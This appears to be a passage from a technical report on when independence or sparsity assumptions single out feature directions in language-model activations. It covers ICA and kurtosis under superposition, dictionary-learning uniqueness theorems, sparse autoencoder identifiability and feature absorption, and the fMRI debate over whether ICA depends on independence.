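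The non-Gaussian directions are the same in both rows of the table, as the theorem of Kagan, Linnik and Rao guarantees. On/off features are never Gaussian, so if they are independent and point along different lines, superposition alone doesn't make their directions ambiguous. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that kurtosis can find those directions.

### Three or five features in a plane

When researchers in 2022 trained very small networks to store five rarely active features in two dimensions, the networks arranged them as a regular pentagon. Suppose that m independent features with the same strength and the same excess kurtosis κ point in evenly spaced directions in a plane, at angles 2πj/m. For m of 3 or more, whitening only rescales the plane and gives each direction a length of √(2/m). The excess kurtosis at angle θ is then

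(4κ/m²) × the sum over j of cos⁴(θ − 2πj/m)

We can expand the fourth power as

cos⁴φ = 3/8 + (1/2)cos 2φ + (1/8)cos 4φ

For three or five features, both cosine terms add up to zero over the evenly spaced angles, so the sum is 3m/8 for every θ. The excess kurtosis is therefore 3κ/(2m) in every direction. With four features, the cos 4φ terms are all equal, so the kurtosis depends on the angle.

| Arrangement in the plane | Highest excess kurtosis | Lowest excess kurtosis |
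|---|---|---|
| Two perpendicular features | κ | 0.5κ |
| Three features, evenly spaced | 0.5κ | 0.5κ |
| Two opposite pairs | 0.5κ, along the features | 0.25κ |
| Five features, evenly spaced | 0.3κ | 0.3κ |

The small networks also produced the arrangement with two opposite pairs. In that case, a kurtosis search finds the right two axes, and each axis represents one feature in its positive direction and another in its negative direction.

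In the pentagon, the feature directions are unique by Eriksson's theorem, but kurtosis can't identify them. If each feature is on for 1 percent of tokens, κ is 95 and every direction in the plane has an excess kurtosis of 28.5. A researcher who sampled any one direction would see a heavy-tailed distribution and might well take it for a feature. The kurtosis in all directions determines every fourth-order cumulant, and these cumulants and the covariance stay the same when we rotate the pentagon, so a better algorithm based on the same statistics would not help.

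Kurtosis is exactly flat only when the features are equal, but making them unequal doesn't solve the problem. In a plane, kurtosis is a constant plus sinusoids in 2θ and 4θ, where θ is the direction's angle, so unless it is flat it has at most four maxima around the circle. Since u and −u count as the same axis, a kurtosis search can find at most two axes in a plane, however many features there are.

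The log-cosh contrast varies with direction on the pentagon, but it favours the wrong directions. When each feature is active on 1 percent of tokens, the average of log cosh is about 0.169 along a feature and 0.165 halfway between two neighbouring feature axes. The Gaussian value is 0.375, so the halfway direction scores as less Gaussian. It is perpendicular to one of the five features, so that feature drops out and the projection is sparser. A search for one direction at a time would return this direction first, although it matches no feature, and then the only perpendicular direction left, which is the axis of the feature that dropped out.

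Other cumulants can distinguish directions that have equal kurtosis. In the three-feature case, skewness varies with the angle and reaches 0.41 times the skewness of one feature. In the pentagon, skewness is zero in every direction, and the fifth cumulant is the lowest that depends on the angle. It varies between plus and minus 3 percent of its value for one feature, and estimating it requires averaging fifth powers, which depend even more on extreme tokens than fourth powers do. *Identifiable but Hard to Estimate* (2026) is about the problem of finding the rotation of equally spaced directions.

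### Random directions in a large space

A plane is the worst case, because in high dimensions many directions can be nearly perpendicular. Suppose GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions hold m = 6,144 independent features. Each has a random unit direction, a variance of 1 and an excess kurtosis of 1,000. Such a feature is on for about one token in a thousand, so about six are on at once.

The inner product of two random unit vectors in d dimensions has an average square of 1/d and an average fourth power of 3/(d(d+2)). If we project the activations onto one feature's direction, the feature itself has weight 1 and the other 6,143 have small random weights:

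- The variance is 1 + 6,143/768 ≈ 9.0.
- The sum of the fourth powers of the weights is 1 + 6,143 × 3/(768 × 770) ≈ 1.031.
- The excess kurtosis is 1,000 × 1.031/9.0² ≈ 12.7.

For a random direction, all the weights are small:

- The variance is 6,144/768 = 8.0.
- The sum of the fourth powers is 6,144 × 3/(768 × 770) ≈ 0.031.
- The excess kurtosis is 1,000 × 0.031/8.0² ≈ 0.5.

Superposition reduces the feature's kurtosis from 1,000 to 12.7, which is still about 26 times the value for a random direction. A search in whitened coordinates tilts the projection vector to cancel some of the interference, which raises the feature's share of the variance from a ninth to an eighth and its kurtosis to about 16.

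The rule that ICA directions must be perpendicular is a bigger problem than the dilution. If a search has found r features exactly and now looks only at directions perpendicular to them, the same trace argument shows that an average remaining feature can supply at most (d−r)/(m−r) of the variance of a projection. After 384 features, this limit falls from 0.125 to 0.067, and the feature's own contribution to the kurtosis falls from 15.6 to 4.4. The best remaining direction is then about 43 degrees from the feature in whitened coordinates. After 640 features, the contribution is about 0.5, no more than a random direction gets from all the features together. The last hundred or so directions that ICA returns would therefore have little to do with single features, and more than 5,000 features would have no direction at all. The version of ICA that updates all the vectors together avoids this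 decline but tilts all the directions instead.

We can avoid the problem by dropping the rule. Instead, we start the search from many random vectors and keep every distinct maximum, so we are no longer limited to d features. There is still a limit because a feature's own contribution to its score is about (d/m)² times its kurtosis, while the background from all the features together is about 3/m times that kurtosis. The two are equal when m = d²/3, which is 196,608 features in 768 dimensions. At m = d², a feature's direction scores only a third more than a random one.

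### Guarantees for the fourth power

On whitened data, the average fourth power of a projection is its excess kurtosis plus 3, so maximizing one maximizes the other. Theorists have studied maximizing the fourth power as a way to learn dictionaries, usually for Bernoulli–Gaussian coefficients, which are zero with probability 1 − θ and otherwise drawn from a standard Gaussian.

In *Complete Dictionary Learning via ℓ⁴-Norm Maximization over the Orthogonal Group*, Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2019) treat the case m = d. They search for all the directions at once by maximizing the sum of the coefficients' fourth powers over rotations and reflections. They prove that, with on the order of d² log d samples, every global maximum is close to the true dictionary, up to order and sign. Their algorithm cubes the current coefficients, correlates the result with the data and moves to the nearest orthogonal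 matrix, much as FastICA does. It converges very fast near a solution. They prove convergence from an arbitrary start only for d = 2, although the algorithm also succeeded in their simulations in higher dimensions.

*Analysis of the Optimization Landscapes for Overcomplete Representation Learning* (Qu, Zhai and colleagues, 2019) proves a stronger kind of result for m greater than d, that every local maximum is close to a column of A. A search that can escape saddle points will therefore get close to a true direction from any starting point. The theorem assumes that the coefficients are Bernoulli–Gaussian, the columns have equal length, AAᵀ is a multiple of the identity, and the coherence, which is the largest absolute cosine between two columns, is small. As the coherence approaches zero, the theorem allows m/d to be up to about 3.

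These conditions are very strict for a network of ordinary size, and no overcomplete dictionary in GPT-2 Small meets them. With the theorem's constants, even one surplus feature requires a coherence below about 0.0001, but 769 directions in 768 dimensions have a coherence of at least 1/768, or about 0.0013. The theorem also requires equal column lengths, which are unlikely in a network because some features are stronger than others. Whitening makes AAᵀ the identity but doesn't equalize the lengths, and Qu and colleagues say that unequal lengths keep them from excluding false maxima in a related problem.

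Their simulations were much more encouraging. With exact averages and θ = 0.1, searches from random starts found true columns until m was roughly d². The number of searches needed to recover the whole dictionary grew like m log m, which for 6,144 features is about 54,000, up to a constant factor.

*On the Optimization Landscape of Tensor Decompositions* (Ge and Ma, 2017) explains part of this success. It assumes that the m true directions are random Gaussian vectors, with m well above d but well below d². It proves that, among all points whose fourth-power score is at least slightly above the average for a random direction, there are exactly 2m local maxima, each close to a true direction or its opposite. In the example above, this would mean that any peak with an excess kurtosis clearly above 0.5 is a feature. The theorem holds for sufficiently large d, so it suggests this result for 768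 dimensions but does not guarantee it. A random starting point also tends to score just below the required level, and Ge and Ma only conjecture that a few steps of the search will raise it enough. *Landscape analysis of an improved power method for tensor decomposition* (2021) obtains a similar result for a modified objective, whose value at a maximum indicates whether that maximum is genuine.

None of these results goes beyond d². *Lower Bounds for the Convergence of Tensor Power Iteration on Random Overcomplete Models* (2022) explains that when m is much larger than d², the fourth-power score is nearly the same in every direction. According to the paper, no polynomial-time algorithm was known for recovering the directions in this range.

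### Other overcomplete methods and their costs

The simplest way to get more than d directions from ICA is to replace the rule that they must be perpendicular with a penalty for similarity. *Learning overcomplete, low coherence dictionaries with linear inference* (Livezey, Bujan and Sommer, 2016) shows that a common penalty, the sum of the squared cosines between all pairs of directions, doesn't prevent duplicates. Suppose we have two perpendicular pairs in a plane and rotate one of them. Each direction's squared cosines with the two directions in the other pair always add up to 1, so the penalty stays at its lowest possible value even when the pairs coincide and every direction appears twice. The paper replaces the squares with fourth powers, or with a term that grows without limit as two directions approach each other, like the repulsion between electric charges. Both changes prevent duplicates,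 but any such penalty also affects where the other directions end up.

Other methods recover the columns from the table of fourth-order cumulants, which is the sum of one simple term per feature. Wang and Seigal decompose this table to find the non-Gaussian columns and then use the covariance to find the column of a single Gaussian source. For 768 dimensions, the table has about 14.6 billion distinct entries, and we would have to estimate each one from fourth powers. FOOBI, an established algorithm of this type, worked well for Podosinnikova and colleagues, but it is slow and needs a lot of memory, and its guarantee holds only if every source has positive kurtosis.

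Podosinnikova and colleagues designed OverICA to avoid fourth-order cumulants. For many different vectors t, it computes a covariance matrix that weights each activation x in proportion to exp(t·x). In the ICA model, each of these matrices is a linear combination of the matrices aᵢaᵢᵀ, where aᵢ is the direction of feature i. With more than m of them, where m is the number of features, OverICA can estimate the space that the aᵢaᵢᵀ span and then use convex optimization to look for the individual aᵢaᵢᵀ in it. For m = 6,144 features in d = 768 dimensions, this requires storing about 3.6 billion numbers, compared with 348 billion for the full fourth-order table. For random directions, they prove that the method can recover an aᵢ when m is below about 2d log d, or roughly 10,000 here, and they conjecture from experiments that the real limit is d²/4, or 147,456. The exponential weights could be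 a problem for activations with heavy tails, since a few extreme tokens may dominate the average.

OverICA can't recover the pentagon's features either. It requires the matrices aᵢaᵢᵀ to be linearly independent, but symmetric 2 × 2 matrices form a three-dimensional space, so five of them can't be. Three evenly spaced features do give independent matrices, but these span the whole space, so every direction in the plane fits equally well.

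Overcomplete ICA methods with guarantees also depend on independence. According to *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries* (2013), they require any four features to switch on and off independently of each other. Even when these methods find the right columns, recovering each feature's strength on a particular token requires another assumption, such as that only a few features are on at once.

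## When does sparsity single out one dictionary of features?

Sparsity offers a way to identify features without assuming that they are independent. Instead of asking how each feature's strength is distributed, we assume that only a few features are active on any one input. If f(x) is the activation that the network computes for an input x, the model is

f(x) = Az(x), with at most K nonzero entries in z(x)

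As before, the columns of the dictionary A are m feature directions in d dimensions, and m may be larger than d. The code of an input x is the vector z(x) of its feature strengths.

This model raises two questions about uniqueness. If we knew A, would each activation have only one sparse code? And since we don't know A, could a different dictionary, with its own sparse codes, produce the same activations?

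### Finding the code when the dictionary is known

The answer to the first question depends on the spark of A, which is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling*, give a short proof. Suppose that two codes z and z′, each with at most K nonzero entries, produce the same activation. Then A(z − z′) = 0, so the columns where z and z′ differ are dependent, and there must be at least spark(A) of them. But the two codes together use at most 2K columns. The code is therefore unique whenever

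spark(A) > 2K

Any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most d + 1. Random Gaussian columns reach this maximum with probability 1. GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions, so with a dictionary of random directions, two different codes with at most 384 active features each can't produce the same vector, however many columns the dictionary has.

Computing a dictionary's spark means searching through subsets of its columns, which is not feasible for a large dictionary. The coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine between two columns, is much easier to compute and gives a lower bound on the spark. If (s − 1)μ < 1, any s columns are independent, because the overlaps between them are too small for the columns to cancel. Setting s = 2K shows that codes are unique if (2K − 1)μ < 1. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues,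 2025) gives the condition as (K − 1)μ < 1, which is too weak. Three evenly spaced directions in a plane have μ = 0.5, so they satisfy this condition for K = 2, but a₁ = −a₂ − a₃, so the same vector has two codes that each use at most two columns.

The coherence bound is very conservative because it depends only on the most strongly correlated pair of columns. For 6,144 random directions in 768 dimensions, μ is about 0.2, so the bound guarantees unique codes for only two or three active features, while the spark bound guarantees them for up to 384.

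A large spark does not protect against small errors. Two columns one degree apart are independent, but a feature of strength 1 on either column gives nearly the same activation. The two activations are only 0.017 apart, so a slightly larger reconstruction error would make the features indistinguishable. The restricted isometry property excludes such cases. It requires that

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Az‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

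for every z with at most s nonzero entries, where δ is less than 1. With s = 2K, we can apply it to the difference between two codes. If their activations are within ε of each other, the codes are within ε/√(1 − δ). Random directions have this property with high probability if d is at least some constant times K log(m/K).

### When the data determine the dictionary

Whether sparsity singles out one dictionary depends strongly on K, as the pentagon of five features in a plane shows. A kurtosis search can't resolve these features. But if only one feature is active on each input (K = 1), every activation lies on one of five lines through the origin. Any dictionary of five directions that represents these activations using one feature at a time must have a direction along each line, so there is only one such dictionary. Five activations, one from each line, are enough to determine it.

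If two features in the plane can be active at once, sparsity does not single out a dictionary, because any two nonparallel vectors can reproduce every activation with at most two nonzero coefficients. The distribution of the activations may still contain information about the features, such as the fifth cumulant of the pentagon.

With more dimensions, we can recover individual features from activations that each use two of them, by intersecting planes. In four dimensions, the activations that use features 1 and 2 lie in one plane, and those that use features 1 and 3 lie in another. If the spark is 5, the two planes meet only along the direction of feature 1.

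Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries*, proved a general theorem of this kind. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, summarize its conditions. Both dictionaries must have a spark above 2K, and every code must have exactly K active features. The data must include at least K + 1 activations for every possible combination of K features, and these must not line up by coincidence. The dictionary is then unique up to order and scale, given

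(K + 1) × (m choose K) activations

Hillar and Sommer removed most of the conditions on the rival dictionary. In their theorems, only the true dictionary must have a spark above 2K, while the rival just needs m columns and codes with at most K active features. If the strengths are random, the same number of activations is enough with probability 1. For a dictionary of 6,144 features with six active at once, that is about 5 × 10²⁰ activations, more than any text corpus could supply. Far fewer may be enough. The more serious difficulty is that every combination of K features must occur, including combinations that no text would contain.

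### Rivals of a different size

The classical theorems compare dictionaries with the same m and K, but nobody knows either number for a language model. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) allow the rival dictionary B to have a different number of columns, m′, and a different limit on active features, K′. They assume that strengths are never negative and all columns have length 1. They also assume that both dictionaries satisfy the lower half of the restricted isometry property. For A, this means that ‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for some γ > 0 and every v with at most 2K nonzero entries. For B, the limit is 2K′.

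Their main condition on the data is richness. For every set of K features, the codes that use exactly that set must not fit into finitely many lower-dimensional subspaces. If K is 2, for example, the strengths of "tennis" and "championship" must vary freely rather than keep to a few fixed ratios. A finite set of points always fits on finitely many lines, so no finite set of inputs can satisfy this condition for K of 2 or more, and the condition describes an ideal, unlimited supply of text.

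Peng and colleagues call a rival dictionary efficient if it meets any one of these conditions:

- It has the same size and the same limit: m′ = m and K′ = K.
- It uses fewer features at a time: K′ < K.
- It is smaller and uses less than twice as many features at a time: m′ < m and K′ < 2K.

Their Theorem 1 states that any efficient dictionary that reproduces every activation exactly must equal A up to column order. So no exact dictionary can have a limit below K, and a smaller dictionary must use at least 2K features on some input.

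The proof starts from the richness condition, under which the activations that use a given set of K true features fill a K-dimensional space. Each of these activations must also lie in the span of some K′ columns of B, and there are only finitely many such spans. Finitely many smaller subspaces can't cover the whole space, so one span must contain all of it, which means K′ is at least K. If the two dictionaries have the same m and K, each span of K true features equals a span of K columns of B. Intersecting these spans then isolates single directions, as with the planes in four dimensions.

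To rule out a smaller rival, Peng and colleagues draw a link from each true direction to every column of B in its sparse code. If K′ is less than 2K, two facts hold:

- Any set of up to 2K true directions has links to at least as many columns as it has members, because the directions are independent and fewer columns couldn't span them.
- Any set of up to K true directions has links to at most 2K − 1 columns in total, because a single group of K′ columns spans them all.

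By Hall's marriage theorem, we can pair each true direction with a different column if every set of directions is linked to at least as many columns as it has members. Peng and colleagues use the two facts to show that this condition holds. If some set failed it, the smallest such set would have more than 2K members. They prove that K or fewer of these members would then be linked to at least 2K columns, which contradicts the second fact. The pairing therefore exists, so B has at least m columns.

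A further theorem gives a much stronger bound for almost every choice of directions in A. An exact rival with more than d columns must have

K′ ≥ 1 + (d − 1)(m − m′)/m

In 768 dimensions, a dictionary with 10 percent fewer columns than the true one would need at least 78 active features on some input, even if the true dictionary never needed more than six. The final versions of the theorems were proved using AI and checked with the proof assistant Lean.

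### Dictionaries that are too small

An SAE may have far fewer columns than the network has features, and it reconstructs activations only approximately. Peng and colleagues address this case with their recovery principle. It assumes that exactly K features are active on every input and that their strengths vary smoothly between 0 and 1. It also assumes that whenever feature i is active, any other feature j is inactive with at least some fixed probability.

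Let pᵢ be the fraction of inputs on which feature i is active, and let T(m′) be the sum of these fractions over all features except the m′ most common. Now take a dictionary with m′ columns and the correct K that satisfies the lower isometry condition and has a reconstruction error within a constant factor of the best possible. It recovers every feature for which

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m′)

where C doesn't depend on m or m′. Recovery here means that one column points in nearly the same direction as the feature and that its coefficient is large on nearly the same inputs.

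A dictionary with only the m′ most common true features would have an average error of at most K · T(m′), so the learned dictionary's error is at most a constant times that. If feature i is much more common than the omitted features together, the learned dictionary must accurately reconstruct most of the combinations that contain i. The span of each of these combinations nearly matches the span of K learned columns, and intersecting the spans isolates feature i.

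The guarantee is weak in practice. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as 1/i², the number of recovered features grows only as the square root of m′. With K = 6 and γ = 0.5, the constants in the proof also put C above 10¹⁰⁰, so the theorem covers a feature only if the features missing from the dictionary almost never occur. In the paper's simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger share of the features than the theorem guarantees, and in its tests on text-embedding models, many features recurred across dictionary sizes. The theorem gives a reason to expect that common features are recoverable, but it can't predict how many an actual SAE will find.

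The assumption that no feature always accompanies another fails when features form a hierarchy. A "dog" feature, for example, may be active only when "animal" is. Peng and colleagues extend the principle to families of one parent and two children, where every active family contributes the parent and exactly one child. The dictionary then recovers all three features of every sufficiently common family, but only in the sense of when they are active. It can't determine the child's direction, because for any number t

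z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ = (z₁ + tz₂)a₁ + z₂(a₂ − ta₁)

If a₁ is "animal" and a₂ is "dog", we can subtract some of the animal direction from the dog direction and compensate by increasing the animal feature's strength. Each feature is still active on the same inputs as before, as long as the new strength stays positive. A researcher who adds the learned dog direction to an activation may therefore also be adding an arbitrary amount of "animal".

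### Why trained SAEs fall outside the theorems

Even without a hierarchy, the same substitution can give a wrong dictionary if K is set too high. Suppose we allow K + 1 active features instead of K, and replace a₂ by the direction of a₂ − ta₁ for some small positive t. An input with feature 2 but not feature 1 now needs both columns, since a₂ = (a₂ − ta₁) + ta₁, but that is only one more than before. The new dictionary therefore reproduces every activation exactly and is as large as the true one, even though one of its directions is wrong. If we allow fewer than K features, Theorem 1 rules out exact reconstruction, and training may merge features that often occur together. Real inputs probably vary in how many features they activate, so there may be no single correct K, although Peng and colleagues found some tolerance for a wrong K in their simulations.

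Exact reconstruction is a separate problem. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) apply the spark condition to top-k SAEs, whose encoder keeps the k largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero. They prove that the learned dictionary's spark exceeds 2k if the SAE reconstructs every training activation perfectly and every possible k-sparse code is the encoder's output for some activation. If z is the code of an activation x and A is the dictionary, perfect reconstruction means that x = Az, so encoding Az must return z. Two different codes therefore can't produce the same activation, because the encoder would have to return both. Given enough varied data, Hillar and Sommer's theorem then implies that two such SAEs have the same dictionary.

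The proof is valid, but no SAE with more columns than dimensions can meet its conditions when k is 2 or more. The encoder in the proof uses the inner products of x with the columns as coefficients. For x = a₁ + a₂, the coefficient of feature 1 is 1 + a₁·a₂, which equals the correct value of 1 only if the two columns are perpendicular. Every pair of columns would have to be perpendicular, and a d-dimensional space can contain at most d such columns.

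Training a separate encoder matrix W doesn't solve the problem. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that a linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity can't recover all K-sparse codes when K is at least 2 and m is greater than d. To be right for every pair of active features, each feature's coefficient must not depend on the directions of the others, so WA would have to be the m × m identity matrix. This is impossible because the identity has rank m and WA has rank at most d. In the paper's GPT-2 experiments, more expressive encoders also gave more interpretable features.

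An SAE can still learn a good dictionary with an imperfect encoder. Song and colleagues generated data from 16 random directions in 8 dimensions, with three active at a time. The columns of a top-k SAE matched the true directions with an average absolute cosine of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for a standard SAE. But the data were unusually favorable, since 50,000 samples is over 20 times the number in the classical theorem. Wang and colleagues tried a harder case with 100 directions in 80 dimensions, where five were active at a time and some were active much more often than others. An ordinary top-k SAE reached an average cosine of only 0.48 with the true directions. A version trained to put the most useful features first reached 0.81, with less than a third of the reconstruction error. The ordinary SAE's training had therefore stopped at a poor solution rather than an equally good alternative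 dictionary.

Trained dictionaries may also be badly conditioned, meaning that the directions of features active together are nearly linearly dependent. Most SAEs don't allow negative coefficients, so they need two columns, a and roughly −a, to represent a property that can be positive or negative. If the two columns are exactly opposite, the spark is 2 and none of the uniqueness theorems applies, even for K = 1.

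### Changing the SAE to make it identifiable

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) aims for statistical identifiability, which means that independent training runs on unlimited data should give nearly the same dictionary and codes, up to order and sign. Researchers can test this without knowing the true features. Runs that give the same dictionary can still give different codes. The paper proves that, for some dictionaries, any continuous encoder can be replaced by another encoder that is equally accurate but activates different features on some inputs.

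They make three changes to the usual top-k SAE:

- The encoder keeps the k coefficients with the largest absolute values, so one column can represent both a direction and its opposite.
- A penalty discourages overlap between columns that are likely to be active together.
- The encoder computes the code in five steps instead of one and takes its previous estimate into account each time.

The penalty comes from a relaxed version of the restricted isometry property. Nelson and colleagues check only the combinations of columns that come from pooling the active features of two actual inputs, rather than every combination. They prove that if two SAEs satisfy this condition and have low error on almost every input, their dictionaries and codes nearly agree, and the difference shrinks to zero as the error does. The data doesn't have to include every combination of features, but it must be varied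 enough that, for example, each feature is sometimes the only one that two inputs share.

For a set of s columns, the penalty equals s − 1 times the average squared cosine between them. Eighty random directions in 768 dimensions would give about 79/768, or 0.103. On activations from Pythia-160M, a small open language model, the penalty reduced this measure from 0.183 to 0.114, so the columns overlapped little more than random directions would. But the measure is an average, and the theorem depends on the worst combination of columns.

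Nelson and colleagues tested each version on artificial data with 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, and on Pythia-160M with dictionaries of the same size and 40 active features. In the table, dictionary match is the average absolute cosine between paired columns from two runs. Code overlap is the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

| SAE version | Artificial data: error | Artificial data: dictionary match | Artificial data: code overlap | Pythia-160M: error | Pythia-160M: dictionary match | Pythia-160M: code overlap |
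|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary top-k | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| Both signs allowed | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| Both signs and penalty | 0.318 | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| Both signs, penalty and five-step encoder | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

The artificial data put the ordinary SAE at a disadvantage because the true strengths can be positive or negative. Even so, the last row shows that two runs can agree almost perfectly when the data follow the sparse model and the encoder is good enough. Training used about 82 million samples, while the classical theorem would require about 10⁹⁸ for 4,096 features with 40 active, so the theorem's sample count is a very poor guide to how much data a training run needs.

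On Pythia-160M, the five-step encoder gave the lowest error but the least agreement between runs. Nelson and colleagues conclude that the remaining obstacle is optimization. Alternatively, Pythia's activations may not follow a sparse model with 4,096 features and 40 active at a time, in which case there may be no single dictionary for the runs to recover. The penalty reduced code overlap on Pythia-160M but raised it from 0.524 to 0.585 on DINOv2, an image model.

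More stable features were not more useful in these tests. On Pythia-160M, the version that allowed both signs had the most consistent dictionary and codes, but it did slightly worse than the ordinary top-k SAE on all four measures from SAEBench, a standard benchmark. These measure how well the reconstructed activations preserve the model's predictions and how cleanly the features correspond to known concepts.

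## What happens when the features are not independent?

Every labrador is a dog, no token is both a comma and a digit, and legal terms tend to appear in formal writing. If a language model has features for these properties, the features can't be independent, so Comon's theorem doesn't apply. A kurtosis search or an SAE will still return directions, but what those directions mean depends on how the features are related.

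### A parent and its child

Suppose that a "dog" feature is on for 1 percent of tokens and a "labrador" feature for 0.1 percent, always together with "dog". If their directions are a₁ and a₂, the network adds a₁ to the activation on the 0.9 percent of tokens about other dogs, and a₁ + a₂ on the 0.1 percent about labradors. A projection vector can respond to these two events with any strengths, say α for other dogs and β for labradors. Both events are so rare that we can ignore the mean, which gives

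variance ≈ 0.009α² + 0.001β²

fourth moment ≈ 0.009α⁴ + 0.001β⁴

Let t be the share of the variance that comes from labrador tokens. Dividing the fourth moment by the squared variance gives

kurtosis ≈ (1 − t)²/0.009 + t²/0.001

| What the projection responds to | t | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs except labradors | 0 | 111 |
| All dogs equally | 0.1 | 100 |
| Labradors 1.5 times as strongly as other dogs | 0.2 | 111 |
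| Labradors 3 times as strongly as other dogs | 0.5 | 278 |
| Labradors only | 1 | 1,000 |

The peaks are "labrador" and "dog but not labrador". The parent feature, "dog", is exactly at the minimum between them, so a search that starts there and climbs will leave it. The exact formula for the excess kurtosis of on/off features gives 995 for "labrador", 106 for "dog but not labrador" and 95 for "dog", so the approximation doesn't change the ranking.

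ICA couldn't return both "dog" and "labrador" even if kurtosis favoured them. It requires projection vectors to be perpendicular in whitened coordinates, and theirs aren't, because the two features have a correlation of 0.31. "Labrador" and "dog but not labrador" have a correlation of only −0.003, so their vectors are almost perpendicular.

The columns for the two peaks are a₁ for "dog but not labrador" and a₁ + a₂ for "labrador". The first column is the true direction of "dog", but its projection vector misses labradors. The second projection vector detects labradors correctly, but its column includes the "dog" direction. The hierarchy theorem of Peng and colleagues also allows this inclusion.

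A common feature can lose its peak without a strict hierarchy. Let features A and B be on for small fractions a and b of tokens, and both on for a fraction r. A projection that responds to A with strength 1 and to B with a small strength β has a variance of about a + 2rβ + bβ² and a fourth moment of about a + 4rβ + 6rβ². In the kurtosis, the terms in β cancel. The term in β² is negative, which makes A a local maximum, only if

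3r/b − 2r²/(ab) < 1

For A to remain a peak, it must be on for less than half of B's tokens if the two are equally common, and less than about a third if B is much rarer. "Dog" could therefore stop being a peak because 40 percent of the tokens about some rare topic, such as veterinary clinics, are also about dogs.

### Feature absorption in sparse autoencoders

SAEs make the same substitution. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) generated artificial activations from four perpendicular directions of length 1. One feature was on for 25 percent of inputs and the other three for 5 percent each. When the features were independent, an SAE with four columns recovered all of them. The researchers then made one of the rarer features (the child) come on only when the common feature (the parent) was on. The parent's column still had the right direction, but its coefficient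 was zero whenever the child was on, and the child's column became the sum of the two directions. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, because the child's column absorbs the parent's direction.

The sparsity penalty explains why training favours absorption. On an input with both features, the true directions a₁ and a₂ each need a coefficient of 1, for a total of 2. A single column of length 1 along a₁ + a₂ gives the same activation with one coefficient of √2, or about 1.41. Reconstruction is perfect either way, so the single column has the lower training loss.

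The same thing happens in language models. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, one SAE feature was on for most tokens that start with S, but for the token "short" it was off and a feature for that word was on instead. The "short" feature's column had a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction a linear classifier found, about a fifth of the main feature's cosine. But its coefficient was about five times as large, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Removing the "short" feature's contribution had a large effect on the model's ability to name the first letter, but the effect was no longer significant when Chanin and colleagues first took the "starts with S" direction out of the column. So the model used the information that "short" starts with S, and someone who relied on the main SAE feature would have missed it.

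Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones. Changing an SAE's size or sparsity helped only partly.

*Tree SAE* (2026) describes a related problem that affects even independent features. An SAE may learn a "red triangle" feature instead of "red" and "triangle", because one active feature is sparser than two. A kurtosis search doesn't have this problem, because no linear projection can respond to red triangles without also responding to other red things or other triangles, and independent features satisfy the ICA model.

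### Exclusive features and the dispute over brain scans

Features that exclude each other can still be recovered well if they are rare. If two such features are on for fractions p₁ and p₂ of tokens, their covariance is −p₁p₂, which is tiny, and the kurtosis of their mixtures is almost the same as if they were independent. But kurtosis can fail to distinguish common features that exclude each other. If every token belongs to exactly one of three equally common categories, for example, the whitened activations lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle, and their excess kurtosis is −1.5 in every direction of its plane. Skewness still distinguishes the categories because it is highest in the directions of the corners.

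Brain researchers have disagreed about whether ICA needs independence. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures activity in thousands of small volumes of the brain, called voxels. ICA splits the recording into maps of activity, with voxels corresponding to the tokens in this report. *Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does not select for independence* (Daubechies, Roussos and colleagues, 2009) argued that there is no physical reason for these maps to be independent, and that ICA succeeds because they are sparse.

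They also explained why sparse maps can look independent. Suppose that two maps each have 100 active voxels out of 10,000. To be exactly independent, they must share 100 × 100/10,000 = 1 active voxel, so maps with no overlap are only one shared voxel short. If each map had 3,000 active voxels, they would have to share 900 to be independent.

In one set of simulations, each map had an active region on a weaker background. FastICA and Infomax, another common ICA algorithm, separated maps with small active regions even when the maps were somewhat dependent. Both algorithms did badly when the regions were larger, whether or not the maps were independent.

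In *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence*, Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues (2013) replied that the larger regions gave the maps a kurtosis close to zero. They repeated the experiment with independent maps and added ICA-EBM, an algorithm that handles a wider range of distributions. The errors in the table run from 0 to 1, and Calhoun and colleagues count anything below 0.1 as good.

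| Active region | Excess kurtosis of the two maps | FastICA error | Infomax error | ICA-EBM error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.88 and 0.81 | 0.038 | 0.023 | 0.039 |
| Medium | 0.26 and 0.09 | 0.146 | 0.743 | 0.049 |
| Large | 0.00 and 0.08 | 0.310 | 0.924 | 0.009 |
| Very large | 5.64 and 5.64 | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.015 |

The row for large regions is more convincing evidence than the last row that sparsity isn't what matters. Maps with large regions aren't sparse, whether we measure from the background or from the map's usual value, and their kurtosis is close to zero. ICA-EBM still separates them almost perfectly, so independence is enough if the algorithm suits the distribution. Calhoun and colleagues treat the last row as proof because almost the whole map is active, but that map is sparse when measured from its usual value, since only the few background voxels differ from it.

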